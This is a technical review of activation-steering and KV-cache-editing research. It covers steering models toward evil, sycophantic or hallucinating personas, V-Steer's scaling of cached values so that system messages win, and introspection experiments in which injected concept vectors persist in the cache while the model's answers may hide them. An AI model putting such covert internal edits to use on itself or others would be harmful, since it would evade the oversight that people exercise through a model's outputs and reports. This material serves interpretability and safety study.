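Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every chosen position, whereas the effect of an instruction in the prompt varies from token to token. To measure this effect, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, took a response that a model had written under an instruction, ran the model on it with and without the instruction, and subtracted one set of hidden states from the other at each token. The differences were large at some tokens and close to zero at others. When the instruction was to flatter the user, they were largest at punctuation between sentences and at points where the response could turn either towards flattery or away from it.

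They then trained a replacement for the instruction:

h → h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · z

The direction z is the same at every position, but the strength depends on the hidden state h, through a learned vector w and a learned number b. A token gets no edit if w·h + b is negative. Training minimises the squared difference between the steered hidden states and those the model produces when given the instruction, in the edited layer and all later ones.

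Heyman and Vandeputte steered three models towards evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas, and compared how strongly the responses showed the trait when the text was equally coherent. When they edited a single layer, varying the steering strength scored higher than a constant vector trained with the same objective: 91 versus 79 in Llama 3.2 3B, 99 versus 89 in Llama 3.1 8B, and 83 versus 72 in Qwen2.5 7B. When they edited every layer, the two methods scored within a point of each other.

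A constant edit may do well there because later layers redistribute it. In the edited layer, constant steering left the hidden states further from those under the instruction than they were without steering. In later layers, it brought them closer than they were without steering, and the size of the effect began to vary between tokens, as it did under the instruction. By the upper layers, attention and the MLPs have changed how much of the constant vector each token carries.

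Heyman and Vandeputte also compared steering the question and response with steering the response alone, and found no substantial difference. Edits in the question seem to add little when every response token gets a fresh edit. This is consistent with the expectation that cached edits matter little under full steering, but the comparison did not test how much effect cached edits can have on their own.

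### Choosing tokens under a budget

A simpler way to vary the strength is to switch the vector on for some generated tokens and off for others. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) fix the share of tokens that may be steered and compare methods for choosing them. All the methods use the same direction, layer and strength.

Their first rule steers the tokens whose hidden states are least aligned with the target direction. The second also keeps a running average of recent misalignment. With eₜ for the current shortfall and ēₜ for the running average, it steers token t with probability

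pₜ = p₀ + κ₁eₜ + κ₂ēₜ

cut off at 0 and 1. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ set how strongly it reacts, and p₀ keeps the share of steered tokens within the budget. A long drift away from the target therefore gets more edits than a brief dip.

They tested the rules on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, steering the models to reduce toxicity and to produce fearful or sad text. When they steered the fewest tokens, both rules shifted the behaviour two to three times as much as random selection or rules that steer where the model is uncertain about the next token. With about half the tokens steered, the second rule achieved 89 to 92% of the full effect for fear and sadness.

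The quality of the text also depended on the selection. These are results for Gemma 2 2B on ordinary instructions, with the vector for reducing toxicity:

| Tokens steered | Perplexity | Share of distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 0.91 |
| Half, at random | 30.2 | 0.81 |
| Half, least aligned | 24.5 | 0.89 |
| Half, with running average | 23.9 | 0.90 |
| All | 41.2 | 0.68 |

A model can be just as unsure whether to write "big" or "large" as whether to show the trait, and steering at such a word choice achieves little. The uncertainty rules' poor results are therefore consistent with Heyman and Vandeputte's finding that instructions act most strongly where a response can branch between showing the trait and not showing it.

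Tokens without a fresh edit are not unsteered, because they read the earlier edits. Eshraghi and colleagues include this persistence in a simplified model, which they use to prove that the second rule settles down instead of oscillating:

next alignment = φ × current alignment + constant + g × (1 if steered, else 0) + noise

If φ is 0.8 and g is 1, one edit raises alignment by 1 at the next token, then by 0.8, 0.64 and so on, for a total of 5. In this model, the edit's influence reaches each token only through the one just before it. In a real transformer, a token can attend directly to one that was steered 100 positions earlier, so the influence may not fade this regularly, and it could even grow again when a later query matches the edited key.

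### Decline over a long conversation

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-8B through 20-turn conversations, with replies of up to 300 tokens, and kept the KV cache throughout. They ran 30 conversations for each method, covering five concepts. By the last reply, the cache could hold up to 5,700 steered response tokens.

One method was the difference-of-means recipe of Panickssery and colleagues. Another was their own, which first removes from the vector the directions along which other concepts vary more than the target does, so that it carries less incidental topic and style. The table compares the first three turns with the last three:

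| Method | Replies with the concept | Fluent replies | Replies with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| Filtered vector | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| Instruction in the system prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |

As a conversation grows, an instruction at its start has less influence on the topic, though the text remains fluent. Steering adds the vector again at every token, so the concept persists, but the text deteriorates. Like the instruction, a vector added only at the prompt tokens is not renewed, so its effect might also fade, but this was not tested over so many turns in these experiments.

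Xenos and colleagues link the decline of the other steering methods to the persistent cache, and the decline of the difference-of-means vector to repetition loops. The cache is a plausible cause, since each new token receives its own edit and also attends to thousands of edited states. But the conversation also fills up with repetitive text, which would encourage more repetition even if the cache were unedited. The filtered vector declines much less, which shows that a long history of edits doesn't by itself ruin a conversation. The vector's contents also matter, because every later token attends to the unwanted parts along with the concept.

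## Editing cached keys and values directly

Steering only the prompt changes the KV cache indirectly, but a researcher can also edit the stored keys and values directly. Later tokens receive information from the prompt only through its cache. Pustovit (2026) tested this in *Knowledge Packs* on 700 questions, and two 8-billion-parameter models gave identical answers whether they read the relevant facts as text or loaded a cache computed from that text in advance.

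### Cache steering

Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, edited the cache to make small models reason step by step before answering. Their method has four steps:

1. Build pairs of prompts that contain the same solved examples followed by a question. In one prompt the examples include reasoning, mostly written by GPT-4o, and in the other they give only the answers.
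2. Run the model on both prompts, take the keys and values at the last token in every layer, and average the differences over a few hundred pairs. This gives a key vector Sᵏ and a value vector Sᵛ for each layer.
3. Process a new prompt as usual, then change the cache entry of one token in every layer:

 k → k + cᵏSᵏ

 v → v + cᵛSᵛ

4. Generate the response from the edited cache, with no further edits.

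The edited token is usually the last one before the response, so the model would normally pick the first response token from its final state. But the model computed that state before the edit, so the edit would not affect the choice. Belitsky and colleagues therefore append a neutral token, such as a line break. The model processes this token with the edited cache and picks the first response token from the resulting state.

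An edit to cached keys and values affects later tokens only through attention, because no hidden state changes until a later token attends to the edited entry. Bao and colleagues point out that a steering vector at the last prompt token can also reach the first response token through the residual stream.

The tuned key strength cᵏ was zero in nearly every setting, so most of the published results come from editing values alone.

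### Results and the comparison with activation steering

These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B, in per cent of questions answered correctly:

| Benchmark | No steering | "Let's think step by step" | Activation steering | Cache steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 74.32 | 77.13 | 74.23 | 79.27 |
| CommonsenseQA | 70.27 | 72.56 | 69.12 | 72.32 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 69.42 | 76.93 | 72.31 | 73.34 |
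| GSM8K (maths) | 68.54 | 71.57 | 68.38 | 67.17 |

Belitsky and colleagues tested six models on these four benchmarks. Cache steering raised accuracy in 20 of the 24 model-benchmark combinations when the models always chose the most probable token, but in only 14 when they sampled from the predicted probabilities.

Cache steering changed the form of the models' answers more reliably than their accuracy. The average response of Llama-3.2-3B grew from 190 to 301 tokens on ARC-Challenge, but only from 171 to 179 on GSM8K. Belitsky and colleagues suspect that the models already reason step by step on GSM8K without being asked, which would leave little for steering to add.

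Cache steering beat activation steering in 19 of the 24 combinations, but the methods differed in much more than whether they edited the cache. The activation-steering baseline added a difference-of-means vector in one middle layer at every generated token, while cache steering edited one token in all layers. The baseline was also limited to three strengths, and it hardly changed accuracy on ARC-Challenge or GSM8K. Belitsky and colleagues don't report the length of the baseline's responses, so it may have failed to induce reasoning at all. Steering only the hidden state of the last prompt token would be a closer comparison.

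Bao and colleagues got the opposite ranking when they tried to insert arbitrary concepts into Qwen2.5-32B's responses. Cache steering scored 0.18 out of 2, while their own trained vector, applied at every token, scored 0.92. They used default strengths for cache steering without tuning them. Training may also explain much of the gap, since untrained difference-of-means vectors scored only about 0.3 on the same benchmark in the Gemma 2 models.

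### Does a single cache edit avoid compounding?

Belitsky and colleagues argue that activation steering is unstable because its effects build up across layers and generated tokens, and that cache steering avoids this. They are right about the edited entry, which the model never processes again, so changing its value in layer 5 doesn't alter its value in layer 6. Cache steering also adds no new edits during generation, whereas every-token steering makes 300 edits in a 300-token response.

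The edit does affect tokens that attend to the entry. The line break attends to it in the first layer, which changes the line break's hidden state and therefore its keys and values in the second layer. Response tokens attend to both the edited entry and the line break's changed keys and values.

Suppose the edit adds 10 to the value of one prompt token in every layer. The line break and the first response token each give that entry 20% of their attention in every layer. The response token also gives 50% to the line break, and all remaining attention goes to unaffected positions. If heads simply copy what they read, the response token's hidden state changes by these amounts:

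| Attention layers | Read from the edited entry | Relayed by the line break | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 14 |

The one-step part grows by the same amount in each layer, while the relayed part grows by a larger amount each time. Each additional response token adds another relay. In a real model, normalisation limits the growth and contributions can cancel, so the example shows only that a fixed cache entry doesn't rule out compounding.

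*SpectrumKV* (2026), which studies compressed caches, derives an upper limit on such growth. If errors in the cache change layer l's attention output by at most δₗ, the change after L layers is at most

sum over all l of δₗ × (product of (1 + Λₖaₖ) over all layers k above l)

Here Λₖ and aₖ are upper bounds on how much normalisation and attention in layer k can magnify a change. If each factor is 1.1, a change with 20 layers above it can grow to up to 6.7 times its original size. The formula leaves out the MLPs, which can magnify a change further.

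Cache compression also provides some experimental evidence. *KVarN* (Muller, Bich and colleagues, 2026) stored keys and values at about 2 bits per number, which introduces small errors. It compared compressing the cache only after the model had processed the whole text with compressing it block by block during processing. In the block-by-block condition, later tokens attended to the compressed entries, which altered their own keys and values, and the errors in Qwen3-4B's attention outputs accumulated as the text grew. However, each block also added new compression errors, so the experiment doesn't show how far a single edit would spread.

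Experiments with cache steering give mixed evidence of its stability. On ARC-Challenge with Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy peaked at about 55% with a value strength of 6 and fell below 52% beyond a strength of 8, which is worse than the 53.7% without steering. In another experiment, Belitsky and colleagues tried to make a very small model start with a strategy and then carry it out. Every response began with "Strategy:", but half repeated the word in a loop, and the researchers suspect that the edit was too strong. A single edit can evidently start a loop, although the repeated word in the text probably helps to sustain it.

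A direct test would use the same response text in both runs and keep the keys and values of the line break and all response tokens as they were in the unedited run. Any effect that disappears must have passed through those tokens.

Relays also determine whether a cache edit works. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) describes changing one field in a prompt and refreshing only that field's cache entries. The model's decision stayed the same because later prompt tokens had already attended to the old field, and their cache entries held a conclusion based on it. Recomputing everything after the field corrected the decision. Letting Qwen3-8B reason before answering also corrected it, even with the old conclusion still in the cache. Without reasoning, the same edit never worked. Cache steering largely avoids this problem by editing the end of the prompt, where no later prompt tokens have stored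 anything.

### Scaling the values of an instruction

System messages are supposed to take priority over user messages, but models often follow the user when the two conflict. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) corrects this by multiplying cached values rather than adding vectors to them. Its method, V-Steer, processes the prompt and estimates how much each instruction contributes, through each attention head, to the logit of the most likely next token. In heads where the user's instruction contributes more, V-Steer multiplies the cached values of the system instruction by 3.5 and those of the user's instruction by 0.25. The model then uses the edited cache to generate the whole response.

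With a multiplier mⱼ for each position, the head's output becomes

oᵢ = sum of Aᵢⱼ mⱼ vⱼ over all j ≤ i

Scaling one position's value vector changes that position's contribution to a head's output but leaves the other contributions unchanged, because the attention weights stay the same. Increasing its attention weight instead reduces the other contributions when the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. For example, if the system instruction receives 20% of a head's attention, multiplying its weight by 3.5 gives 0.7 and brings the total to 1.5. After rescaling, the instruction has 47% of the attention, and every other position has lost a third of its share.

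This separation holds only within the edited head and layer, because the changed output alters queries, and therefore attention, in later layers. When several heads share one set of cached values, V-Steer edits those values if at least one of the heads favours the user's instruction.

On a benchmark of directly conflicting instructions, V-Steer raised the share of responses that obeyed the system message from 4–18% to 70–92% in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Adding a sentence that stressed the system instruction achieved at most 32%. In Llama 3.1 8B, scaling attention weights achieved 58–79% but took 2.4 times as long per token, because fast attention software never stores the full table of weights that this method has to change.

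Editing all heads in Llama 3.1 8B, rather than only those V-Steer selects, raised obedience by at most another 1.4 points but increased the share of responses that collapsed into repetition from 0.02% to 0.29%. Editing only the heads V-Steer doesn't select barely raised obedience. V-Steer selects heads using only their direct effects on the logits, but a gradient method that also includes effects through later layers gave nearly the same accuracy. These indirect effects seem to add little information about which heads to edit, although they may still contribute to the result.

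A simpler version of V-Steer, which scales the entire system and user messages, cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 66.1% to 57.6%. Some loss is unsurprising because the user's message contains the question. With weaker suppression of that message, accuracy was 64.2%, and obedience still rose from 7% to 61%.

### Why keys are harder to edit than values

Rotary position embeddings affect keys but not values:

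kⱼ = R(j) W_K hⱼ

vⱼ = W_V hⱼ

R(j) rotates the entries of the key in pairs, some quickly and others slowly. It doesn't rotate values, so a value difference measured at position 30 means the same at position 50, unlike a key difference. The fastest pair usually rotates by one radian per token. If a key edit would raise a score by 1 through that pair at the right position, placing it three positions away changes the score by cos 3, or about −0.99, almost exactly reversing the effect. The same move has little effect on the score through pairs that rotate slowly.

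When Pustovit added differences to both keys and values, only 27% of the model's outputs remained coherent, and he attributes this to the rotation. The same problem may explain why Belitsky and colleagues mostly ended up with a key strength of zero. Their prompts with reasoning are longer than those without, so the last tokens are at different positions. If the cache holds keys after rotation, as is common, subtracting one prompt's key from the other's mixes a difference in content with a difference in angle. A researcher could undo the rotation before subtracting, then apply the rotation for the position being edited. Edits to the hidden state don't need this, because the model rotates the key after the edit.

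Keys are also more sensitive for a reason unrelated to position. *FAD-KV* (2026) proves that errors in the cache change a head's output by at most

2VQEₖ / √d + Eᵥ

where Eₖ and Eᵥ are the largest errors in any key and value, and Q and V are upper limits on the lengths of the query and the altered values. A value error can pass to the output at no more than its own size, while long queries and values can magnify a key error.

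Pustovit then edited values alone. He used 30 pairs of code examples, one careful about errors and one careless, and added the difference between their cached values to the cache for a new task. A score from 0 to 9 counted signs of careful coding in 15 tasks:

| Model | No steering | Best value steering | Examples as text in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 | 1.93 | 3.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.47 | 2.47 | 3.80 |

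Pustovit describes value steering as about half as strong as text in the prompt. Its gain over no steering was 43% of the text's gain in both models. Editing only the middle third of the layers kept the whole gain in Qwen and 80% of it in Llama, while editing the last third had almost no effect.

Value edits also degrade the output when they are too strong. At a strength of 2, all of Qwen's code was still syntactically valid, but at 3 only 20% was. A different value edit, for a formal style, was applied to a cache that also held facts needed to answer questions. Accuracy stayed at about 73% up to a strength of 0.7 but fell to 40.5% at a strength of 2.

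Keys can nevertheless be edited successfully if the edit preserves the rotation that encodes their position. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, multiply the cached keys of an instruction by a constant instead of adding a vector. This leaves each key's angle, and therefore its position information, unchanged. It also multiplies the attention scores by the same constant, which raises positive scores but lowers negative ones. At each token, their method checks whether the steered choice is also plausible under the unsteered model, and edits fewer layers if it isn't. Average accuracy over three instruction-following benchmarks rose from 70.0% to 76.5%, and scaling keys worked better than scaling values.

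## Separating the effect of cached states from that of generated text

After steering stops, new tokens depend on both the altered KV cache and the text the model wrote while it was being steered. If a steered model begins with "Sorry" and then refuses, the refusal could come from the altered cache or from the word "Sorry" itself. Zhu and Zhu leave this question open for Prefix Steering. The same question arises for cache steering. Belitsky and colleagues edit the cache only once, but every word the model writes afterward can pass the effect on.

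Steering can influence later positions through the generated words (the text channel) and through the KV cache when the words stay the same (the cached-state channel).

### One text, two caches

Reprocessing a text without the vector gives the states of an unsteered model, even if a steered model wrote the text. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, use this to separate the channels:

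1. Steer the model during part of a conversation, and save both the tokens and the KV cache. This is the original cache.
2. Run the saved tokens through the model again from the beginning, with steering off. This gives an unsteered cache for the same words.
3. Append the same question to both versions, with steering off, and record the probabilities of the possible answers.
4. Subtract the result for the unsteered cache from the result for the original one.

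Write Y(text, cache) for the outcome. Then

text channel = Y(steered text, unsteered cache) − Y(unsteered text, unsteered cache)

cached-state channel = Y(steered text, steered cache) − Y(steered text, unsteered cache)

and the two sum to the total effect of steering.

Step 2 has to reuse the saved token IDs because retokenizing the text may split it differently. Step 3 has to add new tokens before measuring anything because the prediction made at the last steered token depends on the edit applied there as well as on the cache.

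The procedure also assumes that a cache built during generation matches one built by reprocessing. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) compares 30 tokens generated with a cache to 30 generated by recomputing everything at each step, without patching or steering, and finds them identical in all six models. Rounding differences could still matter in much longer texts. Running the whole procedure once at a steering strength of zero shows how large they are.

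The cached-state channel in this version might depend on the steered text. A model could, for example, respond to the agreement between gloomy words and gloomy states. Berg and Kaiser therefore add a stricter, fixed-text design. The model writes everything without steering, and the researchers then process those tokens again, steering only at chosen positions while the model builds the cache:

fixed-text effect = Y(unsteered text, steered cache) − Y(unsteered text, unsteered cache)

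Suppose the outcome is 0 without steering, 1.0 with the steered text alone and 1.8 with the steered text and its original cache. The text then contributes 1.0 and the cached states add 0.8. If the steered cache raises the outcome by only 0.5 when the text is unsteered, the other 0.3 comes from an interaction between the text and the cached states. A similar interaction can make corrupting and restoring activations give different results in patching.

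Even without steering, cached states can carry information that their text does not. In *MEMENTO* (2026), a model reasons in blocks, writes a short summary after each, and from then on can't attend to the block. The model computed each summary's keys and values while it could still attend to the block. Recomputing them from the same summary text, without the block, lowered accuracy on the AIME24 maths competition from 66.1% to 50.8%. Some of that loss may occur because the recomputed states differ from those the model was trained on.

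### Choosing between two zones

Berg and Kaiser's steering vector represents valence (how good or bad a state is). To compute it, they subtracted the average hidden state for short passages about distress, frustration, weariness and dread from the average for passages about contentment, absorption in a task, relief and serenity. They also removed the ten directions along which neutral passages varied most. They added the vector at each model's middle layer. A full dose was generally the strongest that left the text coherent. It ranged from 0.15 to 0.70 times the typical length of a hidden state, depending on the model.

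Each session used two arbitrary names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". Over 12 turns, the model visited each zone six times and wrote a few sentences about its experience there. Steering was on during the prompts and replies for one zone and off for the other. With steering off, the model then had to name the zone in which it would continue. The outcome was the choice margin:

m = log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone)

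The margin is in nats because the logarithms are natural. Like the logit difference in patching, it is unaffected by anything that favours both names equally, so it measures only what the model has connected with one zone rather than the other.

In 300 sessions with OLMo-2-32B, the margin rose with the steering dose even under the unsteered cache, which shows that the generated text carries some of the effect. This is as expected, because positive steering produced passages about birdsong and crisp air, while negative steering produced passages about flickering lights and dread. The margin generally rose more steeply under the original cache, and the extra rise is the effect of the cached states.

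The fixed-text design, with 160 sessions, gave a cached-state effect of similar size. In one session, a full positive dose raised the margin from 1.78 to 3.53 nats, which changes the odds in favour of the steered zone from about 6:1 to about 34:1. The model named that zone in both cases, so counting choices would not have shown the effect.

Berg and Kaiser compared the designs directly in 40 matched runs per model. The estimates differed detectably in only three of seven models, by 11 to 16% of the effect. The interaction between the generated text and the cached states is therefore small here, and the cached edit has most of its effect whether or not the text is consistent with it.

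#### Controls

Berg and Kaiser tried random vectors of the same length in OLMo-2-32B, 8 on steered text and 24 on fixed text. These had much smaller effects, centred near zero. In the five models with a clear effect, vectors for other contrasts, such as indoor versus outdoor, also moved the choice less than the valence vector did.

To test whether steering simply made one zone's name more likely to appear in any answer, the researchers asked which zone the model would rather avoid. The effect changed sign in every model that had shown one, which rules out a general preference for the name. They also rebuilt the cache for text written under steering, this time with the vector's sign reversed. This could reverse the preference, so an altered cache can outweigh what the text suggests.

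The edit also did not usually corrupt the models' record of the text. As the dose increased, accuracy in reproducing the first passage about a zone word for word stayed roughly constant in five of the seven models but fell in Gemma-3-27B and Mistral-Small-24B.

#### The two models without a robust effect

The cached-state effect was robust in OLMo-2-32B, Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-14B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.1-8B, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B. Gemma showed no clear response to this vector in particular, but the edited cache still affected its later tokens. Random directions also moved its choices strongly, and it tended to choose any steered zone less often as the dose rose.

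In Qwen3-32B, an effect appeared only with the question about which zone to avoid. When Berg and Kaiser averaged the results from the two questions, reversing the sign for "avoid", the valence vector had a larger effect than the strongest of 24 random directions in all seven models. Whether a cached edit appears to have an effect can therefore depend on which question the researcher asks.

#### How much steering, and through which entries

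The valence effect was still positive in every model without the passages, with only the statement "You are now in" a zone followed by an empty reply. It was also positive after a single visit, though in Qwen3-32B and Gemma it was then no larger than the strongest random effect. Berg and Kaiser tested weaker doses in three models and could still detect an effect in all three at one thirty-second of full strength.

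One visit at full strength usually had more effect than six visits at one-sixth strength. The value route probably explains this. If the total attention from the final question to a zone's turns is the same in both cases, a single visit passes on the full edit, while six weak visits split that attention and together pass on about a sixth of the edit.

Berg and Kaiser also combined the keys from a steered cache with the values from an unsteered one, and vice versa. Keys accounted for most of the effect in Llama-3.1-8B, values for most of it in Qwen3-14B, and both contributed in OLMo-2-32B. Attention weights played a much smaller role in the refusal experiments, where the vector was added at every position, so the changes in the keys largely cancelled. In Berg and Kaiser's experiments, the vector covers only one zone's turns, so later tokens can shift attention towards or away from them.

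However, the swap doesn't fully separate the key route from the value route, because a steered key in layer 30 may contain changes that reached it through values in layer 20. The experiment shows which stored entries the choice depends on, but not how the edit spread while the model built them. The cached-state channel also includes changes relayed through turns about the unsteered zone, whose entries change because those turns come after some of the steered turns and attend to them.

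### Asking about an earlier injection

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, used the same kind of fixed-text design to test whether a model, mainly Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, can report an edit. In the first turn, they told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it, and a prewritten reply followed. While the model built the cache for this turn, they added a vector for one of nine concepts, such as fear, bread or music, in layers 21 to 42 of 64. They then removed the vector, asked whether the model detected an injected thought, and measured the probability of "yes" after the words "The answer is".

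| Background text in the first turn | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with injection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| How cached states carry information, plus a research abstract on introspection | 0.8% | 39.9% |

The words are identical within each row, so the whole rise to 39.9% came through the cache. But the text determined whether the cached edit showed up in the answer. Without any background text, injection raised "yes" answers by 36.2 percentage points when the question was vaguer and asked whether some concept seemed particularly salient. With a poetic text about salience and the original question, injection lowered "yes" answers from a baseline of 47%.

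An injection might also push a model towards "yes" whatever the question. The probability of "yes" moved by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers, by up to 8.0 on debatable questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and by up to 25.8 on questions that invite a common mistake, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Under several prompts, it moved more on this last group than on the questions about injection. Uncertain answers are evidently easier to shift, which may explain part of the effect. Random noise of the same length as the concept vector had almost no effect, so a large disturbance alone isn't enough.

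#### A trace that the answer hides

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked the model to pick the injected concept from a numbered list in shuffled order. They scored its choices by mutual information, which measures how much the chosen number reveals about the concept. A perfect score would be 3.17 bits. They read the choices from layer 62 rather than the final output by converting that layer's hidden state into scores over the vocabulary.

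The score was 1.05 bits with the background text on cached states. Without it, the score was still 0.61 bits, although the probability of "yes" moved by only 0.1 points. With the best of 24 prompts, the score reached 1.66 bits, and the model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time but never identified "cats" or "bread".

The signal for "yes" followed a similar course through the layers, appearing around layer 48, peaking near layer 60 and falling sharply in the last two or three layers. A negligible change in the final answer therefore doesn't show that later tokens failed to pick up the edit, because later layers may have suppressed it.

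#### Larger models

Replications on two larger models found the cached effect again, but not the same response to prompts. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues compared them by averaging the rate of correct "yes" answers after an injection with the rate of correct "no" answers without one, so guessing scores 50%:

| Model | No background text | Text on cached states and introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
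| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

The text helped both Qwen models but harmed Llama, largely because Llama then answered "yes" in 97% of the cases that had no injection. These replications used three versions of each vector instead of ten. They suggest that an effect through the cache occurs in more than one model, though the best way to reveal it may differ between models.

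### Persistence without recognition

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) objects that a cached trace can persist and influence an answer without the model recognising it as an injection. A trace of "fear" might raise the score of the number next to "fear" in a list, just as a frightening story earlier in the conversation might. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limitation.

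Lederman and Mahowald's results suggest that noticing an injection and naming it depend on different processes. In Qwen3-235B, they compared steering that continued through the response with steering that stopped at the end of the prompt. The model reported an injection about equally often in both cases, so steering the prompt was enough for the report. Without continued steering, the model named the injected concept much less often when the vector was added in layers 50 to 90, but not when it was added in layers 20 to 40. However, the vector was also added at the last prompt token, so the first word of the response didn't depend on the cache alone.

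The wrong guesses support their view. When Qwen reported an injection but named the wrong concept, 74.8% of its 4,733 guesses were "apple". The "yes" itself can also be mistaken. At one of the settings where the model seemed best at detecting injections, it agreed in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, though it reported injections more often than that.

The objection limits claims about introspection more than claims about how an edit spreads. If the text is the same but the answer changes, the cached states caused the change, regardless of what the model recognises.

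### Edits at paragraph breaks

A much larger test found almost no effect on later tokens. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) steers reasoning models to devote less text to checking their work. In Qwen3-1.7B, the method adds a vector with the same norm as the hidden state it changes. It does this in layer 20 of 28 at paragraph breaks, about 36 times per answer.

Vitenko ran 789 steered answers to hard questions, 1.93 million tokens in all, through the model twice, once with the edits at the same breaks and once without them. For every token, Vitenko divided its probability with the edits by its probability without them. About 1% of the tokens came right after an edited break, and their median ratio was 793. The other tokens could be affected by the edits only through the cache. Their median ratio was 1.00, with 99.1% of the ratios between 0.8 and 1.2 and only 30 above 10.

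This is the cached-state channel measured on text written under steering, as in Berg and Kaiser's procedure, yet the result looks very different. The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Zone choice | Earlier injection | Paragraph breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited positions | All tokens in one zone's turns, about half the conversation | The whole first turn | About 1% of tokens |
| Layers edited | One | 22 | One |
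| Strength | 0.15 to 0.70 times the typical hidden state | A fixed strength of 20 in each layer | 1.0 times the current hidden state |
| Direction | Good or bad states | One of nine concepts | Continuing instead of checking |
| Outcome | Which zone the model prefers | Whether it reports an injection | Every token of the answer |

The number of edited positions should matter a lot. Suppose a later token spreads its attention evenly and each vector is at right angles to the hidden state. After normalisation, an edit of strength 0.3 makes up 0.29 of the state's length, and an edit of strength 1.0 makes up 0.71. Editing half the positions at the lower strength contributes 0.14, while editing 1% at the higher strength contributes 0.007, about 20 times less. Vitenko likewise suggests that the edits may not build up because they cover so few tokens.

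But sparse edits can't be the whole explanation, because the zone effect survived with empty replies and with a single visit. The outcome measure probably contributes too. Most tokens in a worked solution are nearly certain from their context, so their probabilities have little room to change. If a token has a probability of 99%, raising its log-odds by 1.75 nats, the same shift as in the zone example, multiplies its probability by only 1.01. Lowering its log-odds by that amount multiplies it by 0.95. Both ratios count as almost no change. For a token with a probability of 50%, the same shifts give ratios of 1.70 and 0.30.

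The 0.9% of ratios outside 0.8 to 1.2 correspond to about 17,000 tokens, or 22 per answer. If most of these tokens are at points where the solution could have taken a different course, they could matter out of proportion to their number.

The test also leaves out the tokens where a cached effect on checking would be easiest to see. A paragraph that begins a check usually opens with a word such as "Wait", right after a break. Every break is edited, and the direct effect of that edit hides any contribution from earlier ones. A further test could leave one late break unedited and compare runs with the earlier edits kept in the cache or removed from it, to see whether those edits make "Wait" less likely after that break.

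The choice of steering direction may also matter. Vitenko's vector changes what comes next at a break, and that information is of little use at a token in the middle of a calculation. In the other two experiments, a later question asks about something the vector represents, so the attention queries from the question's tokens are more likely to pick up the edit. Model size also differs, with 1.7 billion parameters in Vitenko's experiment and 8 to 72 billion in the others, and none of these experiments varies one factor while holding the rest fixed.

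Vitenko's result is good evidence that sparse edits needn't disrupt the rest of a long solution. It is weaker evidence about whether they can influence a later decision they are relevant to.

### Traces over long distances

It is less clear how far a cached edit can reach. Berg and Kaiser cite *Persistence and Introspection of Emotion Features*, in which Sauers and colleagues (2026) found that brief steering can leave emotion-related traces in the hidden states hundreds of tokens later. Such a trace could persist through the cache, through text generated under steering, or through both. Only a comparison that holds the text fixed can separate the two effects. A trace detectable in the hidden states also need not change what the model does.

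In the zone experiment, the earliest edits could be roughly 1,000 tokens before the choice. Most sessions also had steered turns much closer to the end, so the effect may have come mainly from those. Vitenko's steering removed 99 to 100% of the paragraphs that open with doubt, through the 50th paragraph, but each paragraph followed a new edit, so this doesn't measure persistence either. A direct test would steer a single early turn, insert unsteered text of increasing length, and compare the original and unsteered caches at each distance.
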